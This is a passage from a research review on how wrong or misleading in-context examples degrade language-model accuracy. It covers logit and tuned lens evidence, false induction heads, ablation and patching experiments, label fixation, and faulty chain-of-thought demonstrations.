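Stopping early recovers a bit over a third of the lost accuracy in GPT-J, about a fifth in GPT2-XL and almost nothing in GPT-NeoX. Each average has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so only GPT-J's recovery is clearly different from zero if we treat the averages as independent. GPT-NeoX might do better with another cutoff, since stopping at layer 27 beat the full model on 14 of 16 tests.

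Even in GPT-J, flipped labels had already caused much of the drop in accuracy midway through the model. After 16 layers, accuracy was 64.0% with correct labels and 47.7% with flipped ones, a difference of more than half the final 28-point gap. In GPT-NeoX, nearly the whole gap was present by layer 32.

In GPT-J, removing only the late attention heads worked as well as removing the late layers entirely, while removing the late feed-forward blocks did almost nothing. Any effect of a wrong label has to reach the answer through attention heads, but it could do so in early layers. Halawi and colleagues suggest that the model determines whether each demonstration is correct only around the critical layers, so only later heads can use that information. They did not test this directly.

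Stopping early would be an imperfect remedy, because it lowers GPT-J's accuracy by 1.5 points when the labels are correct. With these figures, it raises overall accuracy only if more than about 13% of prompts have entirely flipped labels.

### A more reliable lens

The logit lens treats a middle layer as if it stored information in the same form as the last one, and it leaves out everything the later layers would have added. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, showed that this can produce badly misleading results. For BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the last token of the input. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens was strongly biased toward some tokens, a bias that the model's real output did not have.

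Their tuned lens adds a correction for each layer:

scores at layer ℓ = W_U · LayerNorm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The matrix A_ℓ translates the stream into the form that the output step uses, and b_ℓ stands in for what the later layers usually add. The researchers fit both on ordinary text to make the lens's predictions match the model's final predictions as closely as possible. They never gave the lens the right answers to a task, so it couldn't learn the task from them. They also erased parts of the residual stream and checked that the lens relies on the same information as the model. In one layer of Pythia-410M, the parts that most affected the lens's predictions were mostly those that most affected the model's (rank correlation 0.89).

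With this lens, Belrose and colleagues found overthinking in three models that the logit lens can't read well: BLOOM-560M, GPT-Neo-1.3B and GPT-Neo-2.7B. On one task, SICK, a three-way test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy with wrong labels peaked at about 40% to 45% in an early layer and fell to chance, about 33%, by the last layer. The peak is modest, but the result makes it unlikely that overthinking is just an artifact of the logit lens. The replication isn't fully independent, since Halawi and Steinhardt worked on both papers.

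Belrose and colleagues also tried using the layer-by-layer predictions to detect altered prompts. They trained detectors on normal prompts for Pythia-12B, then tested them on prompts with an added instruction to print a wrong answer. The detectors identified the altered prompts almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. A simpler detector that used a single middle layer did at least as well on eight of the nine, so following predictions through the layers added little. The test did not use wrong demonstrations.

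Later studies suggest that other kinds of misleading prompts also produce changes in late layers. Liu found a similar switch in two small models when all the demonstrations had the same label. Li and colleagues found neurons in layers 33 to 35 of Qwen3-4B that favour the answer suggested by a false rule.

### From induction heads to false induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that helps a model continue repeated text. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) gives the example of a document that mentions "Llama 0" and later repeats the word "Llama". At the first mention, a previous-token head records at the position of "0" that the token before it was "Llama". At the second "Llama", the induction head finds that record and raises the probability of "0" as the next token.

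Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that do something similar with classes of input instead of exact words. If the question is about a beet and earlier vegetables have the label "sport", such a head would find those labels and raise the probability of "sport". They call it a false induction head and require three properties:

1. It attends mainly to the labels of the demonstrations.
2. It attends more to labels that follow inputs of the same class as the question.
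3. It raises the probability of the labels it attends to.

The prefix-matching score measures the first two. For a question x and demonstrations with inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ, it is

PM = (attention to labels yᵢ where xᵢ has the same class as x) − (attention to all other labels) / (number of possible labels − 1)

The class here is the true class, so a tomato counts as a vegetable even if the prompt labels it "sport". Take six demonstrations with flipped labels, followed by the question "beet", and two imaginary heads:

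| Demonstration | Label in the prompt | Attention of head 1 | Attention of head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tomato | sport | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| garlic | sport | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| hockey | animal | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| tennis | animal | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| horse | plant/vegetable | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| frog | plant/vegetable | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The rest of each head's attention goes to other tokens. Head 1 scores 0.55 − 0.20/2 = 0.45. Head 2 attends to labels without distinguishing between the classes, so it scores 0.20 − 0.40/2 = 0.

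This formula does not depend on whether the labels are correct. With correct demonstrations, head 1 would attend to the same positions, but the label there would be "plant/vegetable", so the head would support the right answer. A false induction head is therefore not necessarily specialised for falsehoods.

In GPT-J, GPT2-XL and GPT-NeoX, the scores were low in the early layers and rose around the critical layers. This fits the idea that such heads cause the drop in accuracy, but it is only a correlation.

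### Removing five heads from GPT-J

To test causation, Halawi and colleagues zeroed the outputs of the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of its heads. This reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with flipped labels by an average of 38.9% across the 14 datasets. Accuracy with correct labels fell by only 1.3 points on average. Removing five random heads barely helped and sometimes widened the gap. The researchers had chosen the five heads using only the toy dataset, so these heads evidently play a role in other tasks too.

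The ablation reduced the gap less for milder corruption, by 31% for random labels and 15% for prompts with half the examples wrong. Removing randomly chosen heads widened those gaps by 19% and 17%.

These averages can mislead, because even a small change can be a large percentage of a very small gap. On MRPC, a paraphrase dataset, removing the five heads closed 116% of the gap for random labels, and removing five random heads closed 47%. The results on Financial PhraseBank and AG News are probably more typical. The gap for flipped labels shrank by about a third on each. A gap can also shrink because the model gets worse with correct labels. On Ethos, a hate-speech dataset, accuracy with correct labels fell by 6 points.

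To test the third property, the researchers applied the logit lens to each head's output separately and measured how much more the head raised the flipped label's score than the correct label's. The five heads averaged 6.5 on the toy dataset. Across 100 sets of five random heads, the average was −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The five heads clearly promote the flipped label, but 6.5 doesn't measure how strongly they affect the answer. The lens rescales each head's output as if it were the whole stream, so the score mainly reflects which label the head promotes.

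Most of the gap remained after the ablation, possibly because the researchers missed other parts of the model that contribute to it. On the toy dataset, removing 15, 35 or 75 heads helped more than removing five. Setting a head's output to zero may also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the labels. If the output is normally far from zero, later layers receive values unlike any they received in training. Halawi and colleagues suggest replacing each head's output with its average instead.

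*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) compares two ways of disrupting ordinary induction heads, using a task that measures how strongly models tend to continue a list in its original order. Replacing the heads' attention scores with their average weakened this tendency, but less than setting the heads to zero did. Setting heads to zero may therefore exaggerate their role in some cases, though the task did not test whether models follow wrong labels.

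### Heads that recognise the labels

*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, a study of newer models, seems at first to conflict with these results. It removed the top 3% of the heads it had linked to each ability, mainly in Llama-3-8B, using eight demonstrations. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were one of the prompt's labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the learning heads, the model still mostly answered with one of the labels but chose the wrong one more often.

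Removing induction heads had almost the same effect as removing recognition heads, and the two groups overlapped a lot. The researchers conclude that induction heads mainly help a model produce one of the labels in the prompt and do little to determine which one. They present this as a way to reconcile earlier reports that induction heads promote correct labels with reports that these heads lead to wrong answers.

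But a head that raises "positive" and "negative" equally can't turn a right answer into a wrong one. The two studies probably disagree because they chose their heads differently. The newer study counts a head as an induction head if it attends to whatever followed earlier copies of the current token. In a prompt for film reviews, such a head attends to every label that follows an earlier "Answer:". Halawi and colleagues also required the head to prefer labels from the question's own class, so their false induction heads should be a small and unusual subset of induction heads.

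The newer result also suggests that the earlier ablation of the five heads in GPT-J may have done more damage than the 1.3-point loss with correct demonstrations indicates. If those heads helped the model recognise the set of labels, removing them could have made it produce words that aren't labels. Halawi and colleagues' accuracy measure would not have detected this, because it uses only the probabilities of the allowed labels.

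### Off-by-one addition

Ye and colleagues gave models arithmetic examples whose answers were all one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, and then asked for 3+3. A model that follows the examples answers 7 instead of 6. All six models they tested, with 7 to 14 billion weights, learned the altered rule to some extent and followed it more accurately when given more examples. Lin and Lee had seen GPT-4 adopt a similar rule, but they could not examine its internal computations.

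The researchers traced how Gemma-2-9B does this with a form of activation patching. They ran the model once on ordinary sums and once on altered ones, copied selected internal values from the first run into the second, and checked whether the answer moved back from 7 to 6. They propose the following sequence:

1. At each "=" in the examples, the model drafts the ordinary sum, such as 2 for 1+1.
2. At the position of the given answer, 3, previous-token heads record that it differs from the draft.
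3. At the final "=", a group of late heads collects these records from the examples and adds "+1" to the stream. Ye and colleagues call them function induction heads.
4. Heads in the last two layers combine the results into the final answer.

Several heads each contribute part of the shift by one. When the ordinary answer is x, one head raises the score of x + 1, another lowers the score of x − 1, another lowers the score of x, and another raises the scores of all digits above x.

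With 16 examples, the model gave the altered answer 86% of the time. When the researchers replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with those from the run on ordinary sums, the model stopped giving the altered answer, and its accuracy at ordinary addition returned to 100%. Setting the six heads' outputs to zero or to their average had the same effect. Replacing the outputs of six random heads changed little.

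Six heads account for the whole effect in Gemma-2, while five heads accounted for less than two fifths of it in GPT-J. This is probably partly because Ye and colleagues chose heads by their effect on the answer, whereas Halawi and colleagues chose them by where they attend. The arithmetic task also isolates the effect of wrong demonstrations better, because Gemma-2 can add single digits almost perfectly. GPT-J is often unsure of a text's true label, and wrong demonstrations might make it less sure as well as teaching it the flipped rule.

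Ye and colleagues argue that both experiments involve the same two steps. The model first finds the ordinary answer, y = g(x), and then changes it by a rule taken from the examples, z = f(y). For flipped labels, g gives the text its true label and f swaps that label for the other one. For the sums, g adds the numbers and f adds one to the result.

The same six heads also help with useful tasks. Replacing their outputs made the model much worse at a cipher that shifts each letter two places along the alphabet, at multiple-choice questions with every answer letter moved up by one, and at addition in base 8. Removing such heads to make a model more truthful could damage its ability to follow unusual but legitimate rules.

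### Does the model know the right answer?

Halawi and colleagues conjectured that a model given wrong demonstrations represents the right answer internally but outputs the wrong one. On the two-step account, nothing has suppressed the right answer, and a correct prediction in the middle layers may just be an intermediate result that the model needs to apply the rule the demonstrations imply. For example, a model has to find the sum 6 before it can add one and get 7, and it has to identify a review as negative before it can give the opposite label.

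As a control, Halawi and colleagues repeated the film-review test with "A" and "B" as labels in place of "Positive" and "Negative". With flipped labels, the middle layers outperformed the final one in both versions, but they did better than chance only with the real label words. The researchers infer that the model is sensitive to whether the labels are true and isn't just learning new names for the classes.

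The control also suggests that the correct answer midway through the layers comes from the model's prior about the words "positive" and "negative". The labels "A" and "B" are arbitrary names for good and bad reviews, so a model that follows the reversed pairing hasn't made a mistake, even though the scoring marks it wrong. Accuracy also falls in the later layers when the model is only learning an arbitrary pairing from the prompt, so a late fall alone doesn't show that the model is overriding something it knows.

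Overthinking also occurs with correct demonstrations. Halawi and colleagues report that stopping at the critical layer improved accuracy on most datasets across all the models. They suspect the cause is a mismatch between classification and the general text prediction used in pretraining. The effect looks small, since removing the late layers changed average accuracy with correct labels by −1.5 points in GPT-J, −0.5 in GPT2-XL and +0.5 in GPT-NeoX. It can't explain the 10 points that GPT-J recovered with flipped labels, but it might explain the recovery of less than a point in GPT-NeoX.

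Many studies look for answers inside a model with a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read some fact from the model's internal values. There are thousands of these values, so a probe can often find an answer that the model never uses. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore urge care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network.

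The GPT-J result is stronger evidence than a successful probe would be, because the logit lens has no training of its own. It uses the model's output step, so it finds an answer only if the stream already holds it in a form that the output step can read. But the model doesn't apply its output step at layer 16, so the lens can't show that a prediction at that layer contributes to the final answer. To show that, researchers have to change the internal values and see what happens to the output, as Ye and colleagues did.

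### Probes under misleading prompts

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, built a probe that needs no correct answers for training. They take a yes-or-no question, write it once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the model's internal values for both. The probe turns each set of values into a probability that the statement is true. Training looks for a probe that makes this sum as small as possible across many questions:

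(p_yes − (1 − p_no))² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

The first part is small when the two probabilities add up to about one, as they should for opposite answers. The second is small when the probe is confident that one of the answers is false. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Without the second part, the probe could reach a total of zero by always giving both answers 0.5, but the second part raises that total to 0.25.

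Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the test question to mislead the models. The calibrated accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This seems to show directly that a misled model still represents the right answer internally, though several details weaken the evidence.

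Most of the six models the researchers tested gave about the same answers with the misleading text as without it, so the main result comes from one model, UnifiedQA. The researchers found that models behaved similarly when the questions in the added text had correct answers. They suggest that UnifiedQA may have done worse because the prompt was unusual rather than because it imitated the errors.

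The probe's score also wouldn't show whether the misleading text had made the model treat true answers as false and false ones as true. The probe divides answers into two groups without identifying which is true, and the researchers used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, so the score would have been just as high after such a reversal. The result shows that the model still separated true answers from false ones, but it would also need to do that to follow a flipped rule.

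More recently, Jiao and colleagues probed models given a few corrupted examples among correct ones. They found traces of both the correct and the corrupted rule in the early and middle layers.

The effect of misleading text on the probe's accuracy also depends on which part of the model the probe is applied to. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the answer. The probe's accuracy was stable on the encoder. When Burns and colleagues applied the probe to the decoder, the misleading text lowered its accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as much as it lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers.

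## One wrong example among correct ones, and examples that share one label

In most of the experiments so far, wrong labels had to outweigh an answer the model already favoured. When a model can solve a task only from its examples, it has no such prior answer, and only the correct examples counteract a wrong one. Jiao and colleagues put a single wrong example into prompts for such tasks and found that it still lowered accuracy a lot.

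### A single corrupted example

One of the two tasks, operator induction, replaces an arithmetic sign with a question mark. A prompt might give 8 ? 6 = 14, 3 ? 5 = 8, 7 ? 2 = 5 and 9 ? 4 = 13, then ask for 6 ? 3. Three examples fit addition and one fits subtraction, so the answer should be 9. The other task uses made-up phrases. Three phrases beginning with "zandolex" mean something purple, one means "blue hat", and the model has to name the colour of a new "zandolex" phrase.

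The researchers tested two Qwen3 and two Llama 3 models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights. Without examples, the models were right 32% to 42% of the time on operator induction and 3% to 8% of the time on the made-up phrases. Guessing among addition, subtraction and multiplication gives about 33% on operator induction. With four to eight correct examples, the models scored between 69% and 100%.

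Corrupting one example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average, and by as much as 58 points on operator induction. Accuracy fell even when the prompt had seven correct examples and one wrong one, whereas the hypothetical Bayesian learner described earlier would have followed the majority.

The results are closer to what a much cruder method would produce, in which a model picks one example at random and applies its rule. One wrong example would then mislead the model a quarter of the time in a prompt of four examples and an eighth of the time in a prompt of eight. For models as accurate as these, the average loss over prompts of four, six and eight examples would be about 16 percentage points. The models probably don't work this way, because the loss varied a lot with the position of the wrong example, but their average loss is far from what a majority vote would produce.

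When the corrupted example turned a right answer into a wrong one on operator induction, the new answer followed the corrupted rule 81% of the time in Qwen3-4B and 71% of the time in Llama-3.2-3B. A model choosing at random between the two wrong operators would match the corrupted one 50% of the time. Both rates are higher than that, so the wrong example did more than confuse the models, but the evidence is weaker than 81% would suggest without the comparison to chance.

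Part of the loss could come from the test's 2,048-token limit. The models were prompted to think step by step, and the Qwen3 models ran in their thinking mode. Conflicting examples may make a model reason for longer, and an answer cut off at the limit would usually count as wrong.

### Both rules inside the model

In GPT-J, the right label appeared in the middle layers, and a wrong one replaced it in later layers. Jiao and colleagues found a different sequence.

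The researchers first trained a probe for each operator to detect, from the residual stream at one layer, whether any of the four examples in the prompt used that operator. Half of each probe's 600 training prompts contained the operator, in one to four of the examples. When one example was corrupt, the probes detected both the correct and the corrupted operator, and the signal emerged roughly between layers 5 and 20. This is weak evidence of a conflict between two rules, because the probes were trained to detect an operator that occurs even once. A probe could therefore succeed if the model had merely encoded the odd example's operator, whether or not the model was treating that rule as a candidate for its answer.

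For the logit lens, the researchers instead asked the model which operation the question mark stood for. Neither rule had a noticeable probability until the late layers, where both rose together. In the latest layer shown, the corrupted example lowered the probability of the correct operator from 0.53 to 0.39 and raised that of the corrupted one from 0 to 0.22. The lens showed no earlier layer where the model had settled on the right rule, which makes sense for a task with no familiar answer to work out first. However, the lens can also miss information that early layers store in another form.

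### Vulnerability heads and susceptible heads

Jiao and colleagues propose that the error arises in two stages. In their account, some attention heads pick up information from the wrong example, and later heads fail to override it with information from the correct ones.

They call the first group vulnerability heads. Such a head attends heavily to the example at some position p, and its output changes a lot when that example is corrupt:

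vulnerability = A × S, where S = ‖output with corrupted example − output with correct example‖ / ‖output with correct example‖

A is the head's average attention to the example's tokens from the point where the model is about to answer. If each token of the example gets 0.02 of the head's attention and corruption changes the head's output by half its size, the score is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. In Qwen3-4B, the high-scoring heads were mostly in the early and middle layers.

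Susceptible heads were mostly in the late layers. To find them, the researchers measured how much each head raised the score of the correct operator relative to the corrupted one, with and without the corruption. If the corruption reduces that amount from 3 to 1, the head's susceptibility is 2. These heads resemble false induction heads in their location and their effect on the answer, but a head can be susceptible without attending to any particular label.

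To test whether the heads matter, the researchers masked five, eight or ten of them and measured accuracy on corrupted prompts for operator induction. These are the best results for each model, as a percentage of its accuracy without masking:

| Model | Vulnerability heads masked | Susceptible heads masked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +8.5% | +10.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.9% | +1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +11.1% | +4.3% |
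| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.6% | +2.0% |

Masking random heads lowered accuracy by 0.4% to 4.9%, so the choice of heads made a difference. The paper's headline gain of over 10% is relative, so an 11% improvement would take a model from 60% accuracy to about 67%. Only two of the 24 combinations of model, type of head and number of heads exceeded 10%, and the average gain was just under 4%.

Qwen3-4B gained less than 2% whichever heads the researchers masked. The paper's maps of the two groups of heads, which show the two stages most clearly, come from this model, even though it provides the weakest causal evidence for those stages.

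The susceptible heads seem to play a fairly similar role across tasks. In Qwen3-4B, 10 of the top 20 were the same in both tasks, compared with 4 of the top 20 vulnerability heads. Masking ten susceptible heads chosen using the made-up phrases raised accuracy on operator induction by 3.8% on average across the models.

### Where the odd example stands

A wrong example did more harm at some positions in the prompt than at others, even though the examples in these tasks are interchangeable. Masking vulnerability heads reduced the variance in harm between positions by 12% to 23%, which leaves most of it unexplained.

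Liu's *In-Context Fixation* reports a far larger effect of position. Seven of eight examples had the same label, and the question belonged to another class. Accuracy rose from 0% to 100% when the eighth example had the correct label for the question and came last. The same example had no effect when it came first. Kossen and colleagues found that models tend to favour whichever rule came last, but this effect is much stronger, because one recent example outweighed seven others. A single wrong example just before the question might have a similarly strong effect, and averaging over positions would hide it.

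### Eight examples with one label

Liu's main experiment used prompts in which all eight examples had the same label. A prompt might contain eight examples labelled "cat", followed by a dog to classify. When the correct label was missing from the examples in this way, accuracy fell to between 0% and 12% in six Pythia, Llama and Qwen models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights, across four tasks with two labels each. With four possible labels, it fell to 0% in all three models tested.

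Every label in a prompt like this can be correct, as when eight descriptions of cats are all labelled "cat". The examples would then fit the rules "name the animal" and "always answer cat" equally well. A learner with a strong prior for the first rule would still label the dog correctly. Systems that retrieve similar examples, like those Mishra and colleagues tested, can easily produce such prompts.

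Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 42% when seven of the eight examples shared a label and 0% when all eight did. Liu suggests that this resembles a phase transition, a sudden change in behaviour at some threshold. But accuracy can drop suddenly even if the model's probabilities change smoothly, because the answer switches as soon as one label becomes more probable than the other. If position matters as much in Qwen3-8B as in the test above, the 42% could also be an average of prompts where the example with the different label came near the end and helped, and prompts where it came too early to help.

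With 16 examples of one label, Pythia-1B still scored 0%, compared with 65% when the labels were balanced. Three sizes of Pythia also scored 0% in five different prompt layouts when all the examples shared one label. Strictly alternating labels lowered the accuracy of Pythia models with at least a billion weights by 72 to 81 points compared with shuffled labels. Liu considers this a separate mechanism, but in both cases the models seem to continue the sequence of labels with little influence from the inputs.

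The prompt's format mattered more for instruction-tuned models. Given plain text, two of them scored 52 to 87 points lower with uniform labels than with balanced ones. When Liu used the chat format designed for such models, the gap shrank to 18 points in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did better with uniform labels by one measure. The finding of near-total failure therefore applies mainly to small models that continue raw text.

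Some of the effect may come from the known bias towards labels that are frequent in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues' calibration method raised Pythia-1B's accuracy from 0% to 100% on an arithmetic task and from 0% to 60% on sorting animals, but left it at 0% on a negation task. Liu concludes that the arithmetic failure was entirely label bias. The scores don't quite establish this, because all the test items belonged to the class missing from the examples, so a correction strong enough to push every answer to the missing label would also score 100%.

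### Do models treat the labels as a complete list?

Liu proposes that the failure occurs because a model treats the words in the label position as the full list of permitted answers. If every example has the same label, that label would be the only permitted answer.

To test this, Liu labelled the examples with a mixture of five nonsense words: "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb". The models had no single label to copy, yet they put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". They had clearly picked up what kind of word should come next. The low probability of "dog" adds little evidence for this, because the nonsense labels may simply have failed to raise it. In the test with four animals, the models gave the correct word a probability of 0.2% or less when they saw no examples, presumably because nothing had told them to answer with a single animal name.

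A variant with real labels is a better test, and it contradicts the idea of a complete list. Liu left "dog" out of the labels, used the other three animals and asked about dogs:

| Model | Probability of "dog", all four labels in the examples | Probability of "dog", "dog" left out |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.82 | 0.41 |

Pythia-1B almost stopped using the missing label. The other two models still gave it a substantial probability and chose it for 44% and 46% of the dogs. They evidently treated "dog" as the same kind of answer as "cat", "bird" and "fish". The labels in the examples make other answers less likely without ruling them out.

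Liu also argues that the nonsense labels are evidence against the Bayesian account of in-context learning, since a random mixture of five made-up words matches no concept from training. But a Bayesian learner might infer a simpler pattern, that the answers in this text come from a short list of odd words.

Another test separated the form of the labels from their content. When the labels were "very positive" or "very negative", three models had a probability of 0.74 to 0.98 of beginning their answers with "very", compared with less than 0.001 without examples. The examples also influenced the second word. After "very", the probability of "positive" was 0.80 to 0.86 when all the examples were positive and 0.05 to 0.17 when all were negative.

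### Does the right answer appear first?

Liu also claims that models with uniform examples first compute the right answer and then overwrite it. Midway through the layers of Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens gave the right answer about 100% of the time with both uniform and balanced examples. With uniform examples, the later layers then switched to the repeated label.

This looks like the overthinking that Halawi and colleagues found, but the lens may simply rank "dog" above "cat" at those layers whatever the input. That would also produce a score of 100%, because Liu scored only one class of test item, for which the right answer was always "dog". Belrose and colleagues showed that the lens can have this kind of bias in GPT-Neo. If the lens ranked "dog" higher for dogs and "cat" higher for cats at the same layer, that would rule out this explanation.

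The appendix includes a reverse test, with examples labelled "dog" and questions about cats. Accuracy was 0% in three Pythia models and 10% in the one with 6.9 billion weights. This shows that the models repeat the examples' label whether it is "cat" or "dog". However, the test covers only the final answers of Pythia models, so it doesn't show whether Llama's middle layers recognised the cats.

Activation patching avoids the problem with the lens. Liu took the attention outputs at the last position from a run with balanced examples and copied them into a run with uniform examples and the same question. The measure was the share of the lost probability that came back:

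recovery = (P with patch − P with uniform examples) / (P with balanced examples − P with uniform examples)

Here P is the probability of the correct label. If P is 0.45 with balanced examples and 0.05 with uniform ones, a patch that raises P from 0.05 to 0.25 has a recovery of 50%.

In Pythia-1B, patching three layers around layer 7 recovered 98.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 112%. Of the 560 possible sets of three layers, only one recovered more. The effect was spread across more layers in Llama-3.2-1B, where patching the best three layers recovered 42% and the best five recovered 89%.

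Patching only four of Pythia-1B's 128 attention heads recovered 88%, but switching off those four heads didn't reduce the fixation, apparently because other heads can perform the same function. An ablation study alone would have missed these four heads, and earlier ablations may have wrongly ruled out others for the same reason.

These results show that the uniform labels affect the answer through attention in a few layers. They don't show that the model had already worked out the right answer, because the patch brings in information from balanced examples, which could restore the right answer by itself. Liu adds that no Bayesian learner would compute the right answer and then discard it. Even if the models do this, they could still fit the Bayesian account, because it predicts final probabilities, which a network could reach through any order of steps.

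### When the answer is always "A"

An earlier test of uniform labels used multiple-choice questions. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in solved examples so that the correct answer was always "A", then checked whether models would choose "A" on new questions where it was wrong. Every example in such a prompt is correct, but the repeated letter creates a misleading pattern.

*From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) ran a similar test on computer-science questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Moving all the example answers to one letter substantially changed the accuracy of small models and still affected the larger ones, which had only about 8 billion weights.

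Stronger models seem less affected by the pattern. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro three medical questions whose answer was always "B", followed by a question with a different answer. The models wrongly chose "B" 1% to 2% of the time. However, three examples make a weak pattern, and there were only 100 test questions. But when the prompt gave no examples and stated that a wrong option was correct, the same models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time.

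Examples can cause a similar problem even when no one deliberately arranges their answer letters. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the right answer to each of the four positions and measured the gap between a model's accuracy at its best and worst positions. Adding five ordinary solved examples widened that gap from 15.3 to 56.9 points in Qwen3-1.7B and from 1.6 to 10.1 in the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. The gap changed little in GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4. The researchers suggest that the letters in the examples were unevenly distributed, but they did not test this by rebalancing the letters. When the examples included worked reasoning, the gap in Qwen3-1.7B was only 5.5 points.

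### Correct examples that lower accuracy

Examples can mislead even when their labels are correct and varied. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) edited film reviews to reverse their meaning and updated the labels to match. For example, they changed "can" to "can't" in "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" and relabelled the review "negative". Each prompt had 32 examples and an instruction to do sentiment analysis. As a control, they replaced the reviews with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east."

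The table shows accuracy when all 32 examples were of one kind. The last two columns use edited reviews as the test questions too.

| Model | Ordinary examples | Edited examples | Neutral facts | Edited questions, ordinary examples | Edited questions, edited examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0% | 56.9% | 85.6% | 48.0% | 88.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.9% | 66.0% | 95.1% | 62.6% | 85.6% |
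| Gemma-4-2B | 99.8% | 83.2% | 100.0% | 46.1% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 100.0% | 92.1% | 99.5% | 39.2% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0% | 99.4% | 100.0% | 96.7% | 99.8% |

Llama-2-7B scored 96.4% with no examples and far lower with 32 correct examples of the edited kind. Those examples also lowered accuracy more than sentences unrelated to sentiment did. Editing fewer of the examples did much less harm, and Llama-2-7B still scored 95.0% with half of them edited.

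Qiu and colleagues think the edited examples shift the model's prediction of what kind of text it will have to judge. The Llama results fit this, because the same examples that hurt on ordinary reviews helped on edited ones. A more specific explanation is that the model relies on single words. The examples repeatedly pair "wonderful" with "negative", so a correct label on a negated sentence would affect such a model the way a flipped label does. It would then do badly on ordinary reviews and well on edited ones, as Llama-2-7B did.

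Neither explanation accounts for the two small models from newer families. Edited examples lowered their accuracy on edited questions too, to 15.8% in Qwen3.5-2B, so matching the examples to the questions doesn't always help.

The effect also appeared in tasks where the researchers left the answers unchanged. Adding irrelevant numbers to solved maths problems lowered Llama-2-7B's score on the harder problems from 50.5% to 28.2%, but did not affect the 13-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions. For logic puzzles, the researchers added distracting facts and reordered the premises. On the hardest puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 57.8% to 51.9%, slightly below its score with no examples, while Qwen3.5-27B lost only half a percentage point.

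These tests also suggest that the last examples don't always matter most. With 28 of 32 examples edited, Llama-2-7B scored 58.1% when the edited ones came last and 70.1% when they came first. Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern with 24 edited examples, scoring 97.1% when they came last and 83.4% when they came first. Finding the most harmful place for a misleading example therefore requires testing each model.

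## Wrong worked solutions and models that reason step by step

In chain-of-thought prompting, demonstrations include the reasoning that leads to an answer, so a faulty one may contain a wrong step, a wrong answer or both. In 2022, two groups altered the reasoning in such demonstrations and found that some kinds of errors did little harm to accuracy.

### Faulty reasoning in early prompts

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, tested the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. The model solved 10.1% of the problems when the examples in its prompt gave only answers, and 27.4% when they included worked reasoning. When that reasoning contained false equations such as 5 + 3 = 7, it solved 24.4%. Similar errors barely changed accuracy on a task about dates, and accuracy rose slightly on a sorting task.

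In a task about sport, the model had to judge whether a sentence such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line" was plausible, by naming the player's sport and checking that the action belonged to it. When the examples assigned actions to the wrong sports, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 46.0%, below the 71.1% the model scored without reasoning. Comparing the two facts is the whole method in this task, whereas a worked word problem with a false sum still shows the right method. The researchers suggest that the model may have been actively producing wrong answers, though 46% is also close to what guessing would give.

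Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, made more drastic changes. They tested text-davinci-002 on 800 GSM8K problems and rewrote the reasoning in every example. One example asks how many chocolates are left if Leah has 32, her sister has 42 and they eat 35:

| Reasoning in the examples | The chocolate example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 15.4% |
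| Valid | 32 + 42 = 74, 74 − 35 = 39 | 48.5% |
| Invalid steps | 42 − 32 = 10, 10 + 35 = 45, 45 − 6 = 39 | 39.5% |
| Words from another problem | Patricia's hair: 32 + 42 = 74, 74 − 35 = 39 | 32.8% |
| Other numbers | Leah's chocolates: 19 + 31 = 50, 50 − 29 = 21 | 27.5% |
| Steps out of order | They eat 74, which leaves 32 | 23.1% |
| Other words and numbers | Patricia's hair: 19 + 31 = 50, 50 − 29 = 21 | 11.0% |

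Invalid steps in the worked solutions lowered accuracy by 9 points, and reasoning taken from another problem lowered it below what the model scored with no reasoning. According to the paper, the model kept over 80% of its performance with invalid steps, but that figure includes the 15.4% it scored without any reasoning. The model kept 73% of the improvement that valid reasoning gave.

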